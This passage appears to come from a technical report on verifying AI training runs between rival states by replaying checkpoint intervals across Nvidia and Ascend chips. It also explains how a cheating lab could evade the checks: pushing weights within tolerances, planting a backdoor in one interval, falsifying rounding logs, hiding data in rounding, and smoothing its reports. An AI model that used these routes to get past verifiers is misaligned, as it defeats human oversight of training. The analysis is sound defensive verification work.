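A verifier checks each interval from the prover's own checkpoint, so every interval gets a fresh allowance. Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals of 100 steps. Each step adds an honest difference of 10⁻⁶ of the size of the weights, and existing differences neither grow nor shrink. If the errors all point the same way, the honest difference after one interval is 10⁻⁴, and a safety factor of 3 makes the tolerance 3 × 10⁻⁴. A prover could use the whole allowance every time to push the weights in a direction of its choice:

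| Direction of the pushes | Effect of later training | Total after 1,000 intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | Leaves them in place | 0.3 |
| Random | Leaves them in place | 0.0095 |
| Always the same | Shrinks them by 1% per step | 0.0005 |

Two unrelated sets of weights are only about 1.4 apart on this scale, so a total of 0.3 is very large. Random pushes mostly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of intervals. In the last row, later training undoes most of each push, so the total levels off at 1.6 times a single push.

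Shorter intervals don't solve this. If each interval were one step, each interval's tolerance would be 3 × 10⁻⁶, but there would be 100,000 intervals, so the total would again be 0.3.

Pushes to the weights last only in flat directions of the loss, where later training doesn't tend to reverse them. Gradient comparisons are least sensitive in those same directions, which is the strongest reason to test weights and gradients together.

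In OVIG's experiments, a simulated attacker pushed Qwen3-4B for 100 steps within the limits and, in the median case, achieved about 1/71,000 of the change it needed. If the effect kept growing in proportion to the number of steps, a million steps would achieve about 14% of that change. But if BF16 training required limits a thousand times looser, and the effect grew in proportion to the limits too, about 7,100 steps would be enough. Both figures are rough extrapolations, and the attacker targeted the predictions that were easiest to change.

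One remedy is to limit the total deviation over the run as well as the deviation in each interval. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) does this for training with differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single person's record has much influence on the model. Untrusted GPUs compute the gradients, and a protected area of the CPU recomputes a sample of them. Ge and colleagues assume that an attacker can exploit the tolerance for honest differences. They accept small differences, reject large ones and class those in between as ambiguous. They keep a running ledger of the differences they tolerate on the checked steps and cap the total. From this they derive a high-probability limit on how much deviation can get past the checks over the whole run.

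A ledger would work well against a prover whose differences are always close to the tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 1 and honest differences average 0.1. Over 1,000 checked intervals, an honest prover's differences would total about 100, while those of a prover that used 0.9 each time would total 900. A cap of 200 on the total would easily separate the two. But the ledger wouldn't detect a prover that kept its differences at the honest size and controlled only their direction.

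### Testing the direction

A verifier could look for a common direction by keeping the signs of the differences. Let $d_i$ be the declared weights minus the replayed weights in checked interval $i$. The verifier adds these up and computes

$$R = \frac{\left\lVert \sum_i d_i \right\rVert}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lVert d_i \rVert^2}}$$

If the differences are unrelated, $R$ is close to 1. If they all have the same size and direction, $R$ is the square root of the number of intervals, or about 32 for 1,000 intervals. The test could detect pushes much smaller than the honest differences. For example, if each interval has an honest difference of size 1 in a random direction and a push of size 0.1 in a fixed direction, $R$ is about 3.3 after 1,000 intervals. The verifier needs to store only a running sum the size of the model.

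None of the interval tests above does this. OVIG discards the signs, and the weight tests use only the length of the difference.

But honest differences may also have a common direction. Nvidia's matrix units truncate, and Ascend's may round to nearest. If so, every multiplication would have the same small bias, and some of it could reach the weights. An honest bias of 0.1 would give the same $R$ as the dishonest push. *Every Activation Boosted* is mildly reassuring because the loss differences between two kinds of chip fluctuated around zero, but the loss is a single number and may not reveal a steady drift in the weights.

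The verifier could measure the honest bias on supervised Ascend chips and subtract it before computing $R$. This would take a lot of calibration, because with a bias of 0.1 and random differences of size 1, the average of 100 honest intervals would still contain as much noise as bias. The bias probably also changes as the weights and data change, so an early measurement might not stay valid. A direction test still seems worth trying, because it targets the cheating that per-interval limits miss, but it needs experiments on real chips first.

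### No calibration for Nvidia and Ascend

No published interval tolerance spanning Nvidia and Ascend turned up, for a model of any size. The nearest experiments each lack something:

| Source | Chips | Model size | What they compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Nvidia H100 (the only one named) | Up to 0.5 million parameters | Weights after 50 steps |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Three Nvidia GPUs | Up to 117 million | Weights after a whole run |
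| Su and colleagues | Nine Nvidia GPUs, one AMD | 4 billion, of which they trained up to about 1 billion | Gradients after up to 4,000 steps |
| Chen and colleagues (TrainBridge) | Nvidia H100, Ascend 910C | 0.6 billion | Final loss |

The largest cross-maker comparison is in *H2* (2025), which describes training a 20-billion-parameter model for 300 steps on an Nvidia A100 and on four other chips that the paper doesn't name. The average relative difference in loss from the A100 ranged from 0.391% to 1.215%, and the researchers accepted anything below 1.5%. At a loss of 2, that allows a difference of 0.03. In the earlier example, the prover replaced 0.1% of its data with virology papers, which changed the loss by only 0.001.

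The MindVL tests by Chen and colleagues did involve Ascend chips, but they didn't compare weights or gradients after a replay either.

The TrainBridge experiment came closest to providing the missing data. The researchers trained Qwen3-0.6B from random weights for 2,000 steps, once on eight H100s and once on eight Ascend 910Cs. They allowed a difference of 0.01 in the final loss, but only between the unoptimized and optimized versions of the program on Ascend. With the same equipment, they could have saved a few Ascend checkpoints, replayed the intervals between them on the H100s, and compared the weights and gradients. That would have given the first measurements for an Nvidia–Ascend tolerance, though only for a small model.

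## Reproducing the other chip's rounding exactly

If an honest replay always matched the prover's checkpoint bit for bit, the verifier would need no tolerance, and a dishonest prover couldn't blame the chips for a mismatch. Researchers have tried three ways to achieve this. The prover can record how it rounded, train with arithmetic that gives the same result on every chip, or train as usual while the verifier emulates the prover's chip in software. The first two methods create extra work for the prover, who has to adopt them before training starts, while emulation leaves most of the work to the verifier.

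### Recording rounding decisions

In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues proposed that both sides compute each layer in a higher precision than they need and then round the result. In their experiments, they computed in FP64 and rounded to FP32. Rounding removes most differences between chips because they sit in the last few digits. It fails when two nearly equal values fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so the prover also keeps a log of which way it rounded.

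The procedure is easier to follow with FP32 and FP16. Suppose the prover's chip computes the earlier sum of 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 as 23.3828144, while the verifier's chip gets 23.3828125. The nearest FP16 numbers are 23.375 and 23.390625, and the boundary between them is 23.3828125.

1. The prover's value is just above the boundary, so the prover rounds it up to 23.390625 and records "up".
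2. The verifier's value is exactly on the boundary, and the standard rule for ties would round it down to 23.375.
3. The verifier finds "up" in the log and takes the next FP16 number above its own value, which is 23.390625.

Copying every rounding decision would create new errors. Suppose the prover gets 23.37501 and the verifier gets 23.37499. Both round to 23.375, but the prover rounds down and the verifier rounds up. A verifier that copied "down" would get 23.359375. The prover therefore records a direction only when its value is far enough from the rounded result, and writes "ignore" otherwise. With a threshold of a quarter of the FP16 spacing, or about 0.0039, the prover records a direction for the value in the first example, which is 0.0078 from its rounded result, and writes "ignore" for 23.37501, which is only 0.00001 away.

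Srivastava and colleagues trained an image classifier with 23 million parameters and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. They used three Nvidia GPUs, the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti. Every pairing of prover and verifier produced identical weights when they used the rounding log, but not when they rounded without it. With unoptimized code, the method made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the prover and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the verifier. A zero-knowledge proof of a single training step took 22 minutes for an image classifier with 10 million parameters, while training and checking a similar step with rounding logs took 6 seconds.

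Storage is the main drawback. Five log entries fit in one byte, and after compression the log took 96 megabytes per step for the image classifier and 20 for GPT-2. The verifier used only 20 to 25 entries per step, but the prover can't tell in advance which ones.

The GPT-2 steps also had only 512 tokens each, so the log came to about 39 kilobytes per token. China Telecom's model is much wider and deeper, and would produce roughly 20 times as many layer outputs per token. With 4 million tokens per batch, the log for one step would be about 3 terabytes, more than the 2.3-terabyte training state. A prover with a deterministic system could avoid storing the logs by regenerating them for the intervals the verifier picks.

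Low precision is a harder problem. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) objects that the method works only if differences between chips stay within the extra digits, which nothing guarantees. Suppose a developer keeps totals in FP32 and rounds them to BF16, and a running total reaches 64 before later terms cancel most of it, leaving 0.0001. One FP32 step at 64 is as large as 16 BF16 steps at 0.0001. The results of honest runs on two chips could then differ by many BF16 steps, and a log that records only "up" or "down" couldn't make them match.

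A dishonest prover could also falsify the log. If it knows which chip the verifier uses, it can find the $n$ values that the two chips would round differently, and choose among the $2^n$ models that result from different rounding decisions. Srivastava and colleagues doubt that it could plant a specific backdoor this way, because every one of those models still comes from the declared data and settings. But they leave open what a clever choice could achieve. Their correction rule also doesn't check that the verifier's own value is near a rounding boundary, so the prover could move any value by a full rounding step. A treaty verifier should add that check.

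### Fixing the order of addition in advance

Arun and colleagues avoid logs with RepOps, a library that makes every chip add in the same order. It computes different outputs in parallel, but adds the products for each output one after another. They tested it in FP32 on single Nvidia GPUs (a T4, an RTX 3090 and two versions of the A100). Training a Llama model with about a billion parameters took 67% longer on an A100 and 374% longer on a T4. Gensyn, the company behind RepOps, has since extended the library to training on many GPUs. In *OPEN-1B* (2026), Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues used it to train a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. Anyone can repeat a step of that run on Nvidia GPUs, Apple chips, or x86 or ARM processors and expect the same bits. To make the bits match, the library restricts every chip to what the least capable one can do. For example, Apple's GPUs treat extremely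 small numbers as zero, so the library makes the other chips do so too. Neither project included Ascend, nor did Rhyner and colleagues' test of order-independent sums.

### Simulating a matrix unit

Emulating a chip starts with its matrix unit. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) wrote software that reproduces the multiplications of tensor cores, Nvidia's matrix units, on an ordinary CPU. They worked out the arithmetic rules by running single instructions on the chips with carefully chosen 16 × 16 blocks of numbers.

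One of the researchers' tests identifies which numbers the unit adds together. They give some of the products huge values that cancel and make all the other numbers tiny. If the unit adds the huge products as a separate group, they cancel before the tiny numbers are added, and the result is the same as if those products had been zero. If a tiny number belongs to the same group, it is lost when added to the huge values, and the result changes. The groups they found on Nvidia's Ampere chips (including the A100) and Hopper chips match the block sizes that Khattak and Mikaitis measured.

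Other tests cover the width of the window, the direction of rounding and the handling of numbers close to zero. BF16 also required a test for overflow. The largest FP32 number is just below 2¹²⁸, but the unit could add 2¹²⁸, −2¹²⁸ and 2¹²⁷ within one block and correctly return 2¹²⁷. An emulator that used ordinary FP32 additions throughout would get this wrong. When very large products were in different blocks, the unit returned infinity, because the first block's result had to fit into FP32 before the second block started.

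The finished simulators matched the real chips in every bit on 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 blocks. The tests covered three generations of Nvidia chips and the FP16, BF16 and FP8 formats.

Reproducing a full model's results requires matching more than the matrix unit. Badash and colleagues found the same matrix unit structure in the Ampere and Ada Lovelace generations, yet Cankaya measured different hidden states on an A100 (Ampere) and an L40S (Ada Lovelace). Kernels or special functions must account for the difference. Badash and colleagues leave attention and the connection to a full model for future work.

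### Rebuilding a closed library

Nvidia doesn't publish the code of its matrix library, cuBLAS, so an outsider has to infer the order in which its kernels add numbers. In *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (September 2026), Yang, Deng and colleagues inferred this order for FP16, BF16 and FP8 multiplications on Nvidia's GB300, GB200 and H100 chips.

Their main tool is a sum that contains only three numbers other than zero: 1,024, −1,024 and a tiny number, 2⁻¹⁵. In FP32, adding the tiny number to 1,024 leaves 1,024 unchanged. In one test the sum had 576 positions, and the researchers put the tiny number at position 0. They then moved the large pair along the sum, always in neighboring positions:

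| Position of 1,024 | Result | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 191 | 0 | 1,024 meets the tiny number and absorbs it |
| 192 to 382 | 2⁻¹⁵ | The pair cancels in a separate part of the sum |
| 383 | 0 | The pair straddles two parts, so 1,024 survives long enough to absorb the tiny number |
| 384 onward | 2⁻¹⁵ | The pair cancels in the third part |

The kernel had therefore split the sum into three parts of 192. Other tests recover the number format of the partial sums and the order in which the kernel combines them. The library chooses from a finite set of methods, so the researchers could build a table of them for each chip and library version. They wrote their own kernels from the tables. On the GB300, these kernels matched cuBLAS bit for bit on 110,753 of 110,813 random FP16 matrix shapes.

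The other 60 shapes exposed a bug in cuBLAS. For example, cuBLAS split a sum of 8,648 products into nine groups of 15 steps, with 64 products per step, which left out the last eight products. When the researchers multiplied matrices of ones, the result was 8,640 instead of 8,648. PyTorch's ordinary matrix multiplication doesn't reach the faulty code, but a program that calls the library directly can. An honest prover with such a program would have the error in its checkpoints, and an exact replay would have to reproduce it. The replay would also have to match the prover's version of cuBLAS, because on the GB300 an older release added this sum correctly.

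Yang and colleagues also built two programs, one for Nvidia's instruction set and one for AMD's, that read compiled kernels and determine whether they will return the same bits. Across 51,152 kernel configurations on Nvidia's GB300, every pair that the Nvidia program certified as equal did match on the chip. This could help a verifier check whether a software update changes the results. But neither program compares an Nvidia kernel with an AMD one, and the reconstruction of a closed library covers only Nvidia's.

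### Emulating a whole model

Cankaya put such pieces together into an emulator that runs on a CPU and predicts the values inside a language model. It models:

- the alignment and truncation in the tensor cores of several Nvidia generations
- the special function circuits, from recorded outputs (the table for powers of 2 covers every 32-bit input and takes up 4 gigabytes)
- the order in which each matrix kernel adds its blocks, with a catalog of the kernels that cuBLAS picks for each shape
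- every point where the software stores a result in BF16
- normalization and FlashAttention-2, including multiplications and additions that the compiler fused
- the sines and cosines that encode a token's position, which Nvidia's math library computes slightly differently from a CPU's

Cankaya tested the emulator on Qwen3-4B, a language model with 36 layers. For the feed-forward block, the part of a layer that handles each token separately, the emulator made no errors on the A100, L40, L40S or H100 with kernels from CUTLASS, Nvidia's open-source library. For an attention block on the A100, it correctly predicted all 71 million values on a text of 4,000 tokens. It also reproduced the full model on the A100 for texts of 32 and 250 tokens.

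The emulator failed to match cuBLAS exactly in one case. On the H100, with a text of 100 tokens, cuBLAS used a proprietary kernel that the emulator didn't model, and 37.9% of the emulated values in one multiplication were wrong. They were typically off by only one or two steps in the last digit, but any error would change the hash. Longer texts didn't trigger that kernel.

For emulation to work, the prover only has to record the type of chip, the exact weights, how it split the work across chips, all software versions and custom kernels, and the batch size of each forward pass. It can run its normal software at full speed, as long as that software doesn't use atomic additions.

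That condition is harder to meet in training, where many backward kernels use atomic additions by default. The prover would have to train with deterministic kernels throughout, and the verifier would have to model those kernels, the optimizer and the addition of gradients across chips. The emulator covers only inference, so it models none of these.

The emulator also doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models such as China Telecom's. Cankaya read the code of one such model and concluded that it needs no new kinds of arithmetic. This seems plausible but hasn't been tested.

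### The cost of emulation

Cankaya estimates how many CPUs a verifier would need to check a sample of inference from a model with 100 billion active parameters. Checking 3,200 sequences of 6,000 tokens per day would take about 3 large server CPUs and would have a 96% chance of catching a prover that misreported 0.1% of its records. A much heavier schedule, with 32,000 sequences of 100,000 tokens, would take 275 CPUs running at peak speed, or about 460 at the 60% utilization assumed in the first estimate. These estimates leave out the overhead of imitating the chip's rounding, which Cankaya puts at a factor of 10 or more.

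A factor of 10 may be optimistic. Badash and colleagues needed 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro processor to simulate one multiplication of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. An A100 at peak speed does the same multiplication in less than half a millisecond. They hadn't optimized their code, and they suggest a faster version that uses integer arithmetic on GPUs.

Replaying 100 training steps of China Telecom's model, with 4 million tokens per step, takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. With a tenfold overhead, about 290 server CPUs could do this in a day. At the speed Badash and colleagues measured, doing it in a day would take about 170,000 of the smaller processors they used.

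Checking single operations would take far less computation. In the scheme of Arun and colleagues, the hash of a training step covers the inputs and outputs of every operation in it. They use these hashes to narrow a dispute to one operation, as TAO does. A treaty verifier could instead use them to check randomly chosen operations, emulating only those. A slow emulator would be good enough, since one large multiplication takes about a minute. But the prover would have to hash a lot of intermediate data or be able to regenerate it exactly.

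### Exact or approximate checking

Cankaya argues that a verifier who accepts approximate matches always leaves the prover some room to deviate and deny it. A prover could hide messages in the rounding of its outputs, change its software without saying so, or slip extra work into a batch. Statistical checks can limit how much the prover hides, but can't reduce it to zero.

Training leaves even more room for hidden data. If a tolerance lets every weight differ in its last bit, a checkpoint with 285 billion weights could hide up to 36 gigabytes.

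Cankaya also measured which changes a verifier could notice without emulation, by replaying inference on another generation of Nvidia GPU. In this table, a ratio of 1 means that the change was no larger than the ordinary difference between an A100 and an H100:

| Undeclared change | Size relative to the difference between chips |
|---|---|
| Another way of compressing weights to 4 bits | 26.7 |
| Another attention implementation | 10.5 |
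| Another batch size | 1.08 |
| Another kernel for the same compressed weights | 0.99 |
| Another split across GPUs | 0.90 |

An approximate check would catch the first two changes and miss the rest. A change in batch size is the most worrying of these, because a prover could use it to hide work. Exact checking wouldn't always reveal it either, since Cankaya found that batch size stopped affecting the results for long texts that the model reads all at once.

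Other researchers accept some mismatch and try to measure it. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes testing how well a permitted computation predicts the prover's outputs. The better the prediction, the less room remains for hidden data. For example, if the verifier's model gives each actual token a probability of 99.9%, about 0.0014 bits per token remain unexplained, or about 180 bytes per million tokens. That may be an acceptable leak for inference. It is less clear how to set such a limit for training, where a small, well-chosen change could matter more than the number of bits.

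Exact checking is difficult in practice because the verifier has to know every component that affects rounding, and the prover has to keep those components fixed. Yang and colleagues note that Nvidia's assembler may reorder additions at a level programmers can't see. If a program comes without finished machine code, the driver produces that code when the program loads, so a driver update can change the results. A months-long run could go through several such updates, and the verifier would need a correct emulator for each version. Checking within a tolerance is much less sensitive to these updates, since most of them change the results only slightly.

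Reproducing the rounding exactly also doesn't settle who is at fault when results don't match. The working draft *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, which is about verification between rival states, points out that the cause could be cheating, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or a mistake in the verifier's software. The check deters less if a cheater can pass off a mismatch as a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every bug as a violation.

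Cankaya's argument is strong where a tested emulator exists. Once an emulator has predicted many millions of values correctly, a prover can hardly blame rounding for a mismatch. If the emulator is untested, the prover can blame the emulator instead, and might well be right. The verifier still lacks a tested emulator for a replay between Ascend and Nvidia.

### What an Ascend emulator would need

None of this work covers Ascend, but Cankaya's list of parts shows what a verifier would have to build:

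| Part | Work on Nvidia chips | Needed for Ascend |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix unit | Tested models of several generations | Block size, window and rounding of the cube unit |
| Exponentials and roots | Recorded outputs | The same for the vector unit and Huawei's math libraries |
| Matrix kernels | Catalogs and reconstructed cuBLAS kernels | The same for each version of CANN's operator library |
| Attention | A model of FlashAttention-2 | A model of the prover's Ascend kernel |
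| Compiler | Fused operations found one by one | The same for CANN's compiler, and for MindSpore if the prover used it |
| Backward pass and optimizer | Not emulated | Deterministic kernels and a model of each |
| Gradients across chips | Not emulated | HCCL's order of addition and the layout of the prover's network |

The functions are probably the easiest part, because every input can be tried. A function of one BF16 number has only 65,536 inputs, and a function of one FP32 number has about 4.3 billion. The published tests of matrix units should mostly work on the cube unit too.

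The kernels will take much longer. The three-number test of Yang and colleagues would work on any chip that lets the user choose the matrices. But the order of accumulation on Ascend can vary between rows, so the verifier would have to repeat the test for different positions in the output. The variation does no harm if it follows a fixed rule, but otherwise the prover would have to train with Huawei's debugging setting that prevents it.

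The verifier would need real Ascend chips of the same model as the prover's to build and test the emulator. It wouldn't have to trust those chips during the check itself, which would run on the verifier's own hardware. Huawei could save the verifier much of the work by documenting the arithmetic of its chips and kernels, and the verifier could test the documentation against a real chip rather than trust it.

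## What a check between two states would require

Suppose a Chinese lab trains a model like China Telecom's on 8,192 Ascend cards under a treaty, and American inspectors have 64 Nvidia GPUs for checking the run. One audit could go like this:

1. Before training starts, the lab publishes hashes of its code, data and starting weights. The two sides also agree on a tolerance and on how many intervals the inspectors may replay.
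2. During training, the lab publishes a hash of every checkpoint, along with hashes of the data order and the random draws.
3. Once the hashes for an interval are public, a random draw decides whether the inspectors will replay it.
4. The lab brings the files for that interval to a room that both sides guard, and the inspectors check the files against the hashes.
5. The inspectors load the starting checkpoint into an Nvidia version of the lab's program, run the declared steps and compare the result with the lab's end checkpoint.
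6. If the difference exceeds the tolerance, the two sides work through further tests that they agreed on beforehand.

Nobody seems to have done this between Ascend and Nvidia chips. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) built and tested most of these steps for a simpler case, in which a customer pays another company to fine-tune a model and an auditor checks the work on the same type of chip.

### Fixing the evidence before the draw

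The hashes stop the lab from rewriting its records once it knows which intervals the inspectors want. Xia and colleagues add a secret random number to each record before hashing it. Without that number, an inspector who suspected that a batch contained a certain document could hash a guess and check for a match. Each record also includes the hash of the previous one, which fixes their order.

Any gap in these records could let the lab cheat. When Xia and colleagues left out individual parts, a prover could swap the base model, train on undeclared batches or forge a checkpoint, depending on which part was missing.

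Each interval must also start from the same checkpoint where the previous one ended. Nguyen and colleagues point out that under their scheme as described, a prover could commit to intervals from one run and submit the final model of another. Su and colleagues prevent this by requiring an unbroken chain of checkpoints from the declared starting model to the finished one. The inspectors can check every link in the chain because they need only the hashes.

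To choose which intervals to check, Xia and colleagues' design uses the first number that a public randomness service releases after the prover has sealed its records. Two rival states could also generate the number together. Each publishes the hash of a secret number, both then reveal their numbers, and a fixed rule combines them. Neither side can steer the result, as long as refusing to reveal a number counts as a failed audit. If the inspectors chose the intervals themselves, the lab might suspect them of picking the ones with the most valuable data.

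Nguyen and colleagues suggest giving every interval the same independent chance of selection, so that the lab can't tell when the last draw has passed. The inspectors can then start work before training ends.

### How many intervals to replay

If a share $p$ of the intervals is false and the inspectors replay $k$ of them at random, the chance that they pick at least one false interval is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

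With 0.1% of intervals false, 3,200 samples include at least one with a probability of about 96%. But the inspectors catch the lab only if that interval also fails the test. If a false interval fails with probability $q$, the formula becomes $1-(1-pq)^k$:

| Chance that a false interval fails the test | Chance of catching the lab with 3,200 samples |
|---|---|
| 100% | 96% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 10% | 27% |
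| 1% | 3% |

If the lab keeps its changes within the tolerance, $q$ is close to the false-rejection rate, and more sampling barely helps.

The formula matched experiments fairly well. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, provers fabricated 10% of a run and the verifier checked 10 intervals. The formula predicts that at most 35% of such runs would go undetected, and the actual share was between 31% and 49%, depending on the model. Checking 29 intervals would lower the predicted maximum to below 5%.

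The number of samples doesn't depend on the length of the run, but the run needs enough intervals to sample from. A run of 100,000 steps has 100,000 one-step intervals, so 3,200 samples cover 3.2% of the training. Divided into 100-step intervals, the same run has only 1,000, and 0.1% of them is a single interval. To find that interval with 96% probability, the inspectors would have to replay 960 of the 1,000.

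A lab might need to fake only one interval. As Xia and colleagues explain, an altered state carries over into all later training, but local checks of the later steps pass because those steps are computed correctly from that state. If the lab planted a backdoor in a single step, checking 3,200 random samples out of 100,000 would have only a 3.2% chance of finding it. Random sampling limits how much of a run a lab can fake, but it can't rule out one well-chosen change. The inspectors should also run tests that take little compute on every interval. Baker and colleagues list one that checks for sudden jumps in how far the weights move, which would force a lab to spread a large change over many intervals.

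### What false alarms do to the arithmetic

If 0.5% of honest intervals fail the test, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 honest intervals is

$$1-0.995^{100} \approx 39\%$$

This assumes that the failures are independent. Su and colleagues measured lower rates in most of their tests with OVIG, but those tests were of fine-tuning and did not use Ascend chips.

At the same rate, 3,200 honest intervals would produce about 16 false alarms. If the lab had faked 0.1% of its intervals, the inspectors would expect about 19 alarms. Random variation in the count is larger than that difference, so the inspectors can't tell an honest lab from a dishonest one by counting alarms. They have to follow up each alarm.

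False alarms also weaken deterrence. Su and colleagues work out when honest training pays better than cheating:

$$(P_d-P_f)(R+L) > S+(1-P_d)V$$

Here $P_d$ is the chance that the audit rejects a cheater, $P_f$ the chance that it rejects an honest prover, $R$ the reward for passing and $L$ the penalty for failing. $S$ is the cost that cheating saves, and $V$ is the extra value of cheating undetected. In a treaty, $R$ would be the benefit of staying in the agreement. If every alarm automatically led to a penalty, an audit of 3,200 intervals would punish honest and dishonest labs almost equally often, so $P_d-P_f$ would be close to zero and even a huge penalty would give a lab little reason to be honest.

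Repeating a deterministic replay on the same GPU gives the same answer, so it can't rule out rounding as the cause of a failure. The inspectors have to change something, such as the GPU model, the kernels or the precision. If two independent tests each failed 0.5% of honest intervals, only 1 honest interval in 40,000 would fail both, and an audit of 3,200 intervals would have about an 8% chance of a false alarm. Real tests are unlikely to be that independent, because a batch with many near-ties between experts could cause failures on every chip. Requiring two failures also lets more cheating through unless the second test is at least as sensitive as the first.

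A more precise test is therefore better than a simple repeat. Ge and colleagues used one in their system for private training. Of 3,770 checks on honest runs, one was ambiguous, and recomputing it in FP64 cleared it.

### Who measures the honest difference

To set the tolerance, somebody has to obtain honest results from real Ascend chips. The lab's own checkpoints won't do, because they may already contain the cheating that the inspectors are looking for. Whoever does the measuring can bias the margin:

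| Who calibrates | What could make the tolerance too wide | What could make it too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides, on a small supervised sample | The lab supplies noisy cards or altered firmware | The sample misses variation that appears only on thousands of cards |
| The lab alone | It picks noisy kernels or unusual data, or adds noise to its results | It measures only under quiet conditions |
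| A third party | Its chips or software are noisier than the lab's | Its setup is smaller or more uniform than the lab's |

For a joint calibration, the inspectors could pick 64 cards at random from the lab's data center. Both sides would watch those cards run some intervals from the lab's checkpoints, and the inspectors would then replay the same intervals on Nvidia GPUs. If $n$ honest intervals all pass, the false-rejection rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.5% therefore takes about 600 intervals, and below 0.01% takes about 30,000.

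Having the lab do the calibration is the cheapest option and the easiest to abuse. The inspectors could repeat the Nvidia half of each comparison, but they would have to trust the lab's results for the Ascend half.

Su and colleagues let the customer hand calibration to the audit committee or an independent service, and they fix the limits before training starts. They assume the calibration is honest, and the committee can check it. This works better in their setting than in a treaty, because the customer has no reason to help the prover cheat. In a treaty, the third party might be a neutral country's laboratory with its own Ascend cards. Either state, or Huawei, could pressure the laboratory, and its cards might run other versions of CANN.

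Ge and colleagues did some of their calibration with an earlier version of PyTorch than the one they deployed, a mild case of the version problem. They later compared the honest differences from the two versions. In six of eight tasks, the new average was between 0.81 and 1.23 times the old one, and in the other two it was lower, so they kept their limits. Cankaya's comparison of CUDA versions showed much larger changes, so a neutral laboratory's figures would need a similar check on the lab's own setup.

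The inspectors also have a motive to bias the margin. If they left out the noisiest honest conditions, they could accuse the lab whenever they wanted. Both sides should therefore agree on the kernels, the data, the percentile and the safety factor before anyone sees a result.

A joint sample seems the best of the three, since each side can see what the other contributes. It requires some trusted access to Ascend chips, but less trust than a replay on those chips would. A rigged Ascend card could widen the tolerance by adding noise to the sample. If the replay ran on that card, the card could return the result the lab wanted.

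### Porting the program

Somebody has to write an Nvidia version of the lab's training program. *SLAI T-Rex*, which describes training the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Ascend 910C chips, gives an idea of how much Ascend-specific work a large program can contain. A single training step involved 206,503 kernel executions, not counting communication. The team raised the chips' utilization from 11.67% to 34.22% by changing how it split the model, overlapping more of the communication and rewriting kernels.

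The inspectors don't need to match that speed, but they have to preserve the arithmetic. They would start from the declared program and work out what each custom kernel computes and where it rounds. DeepSeek-V4 already has an Nvidia version, which helps. For a model written only for MindSpore, they would have to write the whole port themselves.

A test for a port should also be tried on faulty versions, to confirm that it rejects them. One test in *RSIBench-Infra* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that optimize training software, replays 16 batches and requires the loss to stay within 2% of a reference and the size of the gradient within 15%, at every update. The researchers checked this test with a correct implementation, which should pass, and with versions that had no updates or the wrong learning rate, which should fail. They note that these controls validate the test only for that workload.

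Those limits are far too loose for a treaty, but inspectors could use the same controls. They could take honest intervals from the supervised Ascend cards and add subtler faults, such as a small share of undeclared documents or the kind of weight-decay mistake that China Telecom's engineers found. The share of planted faults that the test catches is only an estimate of $q$ in the detection formula, because a real cheater would probably choose changes that the inspectors hadn't thought of.

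### Fitting the replay on 64 GPUs

The weights, one running average and the gradients of China Telecom's model take up about 3.4 terabytes in FP32. Sixty-four GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each have 5.1 terabytes in total, which leaves some room for intermediate values if the inspectors process each batch in small slices. They would have to add the slices' gradients in as close to the lab's order as possible.

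One step with 4 million tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations. If each GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a plausible speed for a well-tuned program, a step takes about 16 seconds. The inspectors could replay 3,200 single steps in about 14 hours, or in under two days with a port that ran at a third of the speed.

Loading the checkpoints could take longer than running the training steps. Each one-step interval needs two states of 2.3 terabytes each, so 3,200 intervals need about 15 petabytes, which takes about 41 hours to read at 100 gigabytes per second. Longer intervals would reduce the loading per step.

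### Measured costs on matching chips

Xia and colleagues' measurements are a useful check on such estimates. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 steps with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They saved a checkpoint every five steps and deliberately misreported a loss, misreported the size of an update, and skipped an update.

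The auditor drew ten steps at random. The first seven passed, and the eighth exposed the false update report, because the prover had declared an update of size zero and the replay gave about 0.085. By then the auditor had replayed 34 steps, since it had to start from the checkpoint before each target and sometimes check the previous interval as well. Checking those eight steps out of 100 took 145 seconds, about 40% of the 363 seconds the whole training run had taken.

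Part of that is avoidable. In a full audit of a smaller model's 100-step run, the software replayed 395 steps because it handled each target separately. An auditor that shared work between overlapping targets would replay far fewer steps.

To choose better steps to check, Xia and colleagues also ranked them by unusual changes in the reported loss and update size, and took most of their samples from the top 15%. In 200-step runs of the 7-billion-parameter model, this top group contained 9 of 15 steps with a wrong learning rate but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. On the smaller model, they timed audits that sampled enough steps to have at least a 90% chance of picking a false one. Ranking cut the time by 49% and 67% for two patterns of wrong learning rates, but raised it by 38% for skipped updates.

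These savings depend on knowing where the false steps are. Xia and colleagues used those positions to work out the sample sizes, but inspectors wouldn't have them. The prover also writes the reports used for the ranking. When the researchers replaced the reports for the false steps with smooth values, none of those steps appeared in the top-ranked group. A treaty inspector should probably draw most samples uniformly and use the rankings to choose a few extra ones.

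Determinism would also slow the lab's training. On the 7-billion-parameter model, deterministic training and record-keeping together made each step 13% to 50% slower, with the largest slowdown on the longest texts. Nearly all of this came from the deterministic kernels, and hashing and saving records added less than 1%. At a 13% slowdown, a lab with 8,192 cards would need about 1,100 more to keep its original speed. DeepSeek reported a much smaller slowdown with its own kernels, and the slowdown on Ascend could be different from both.

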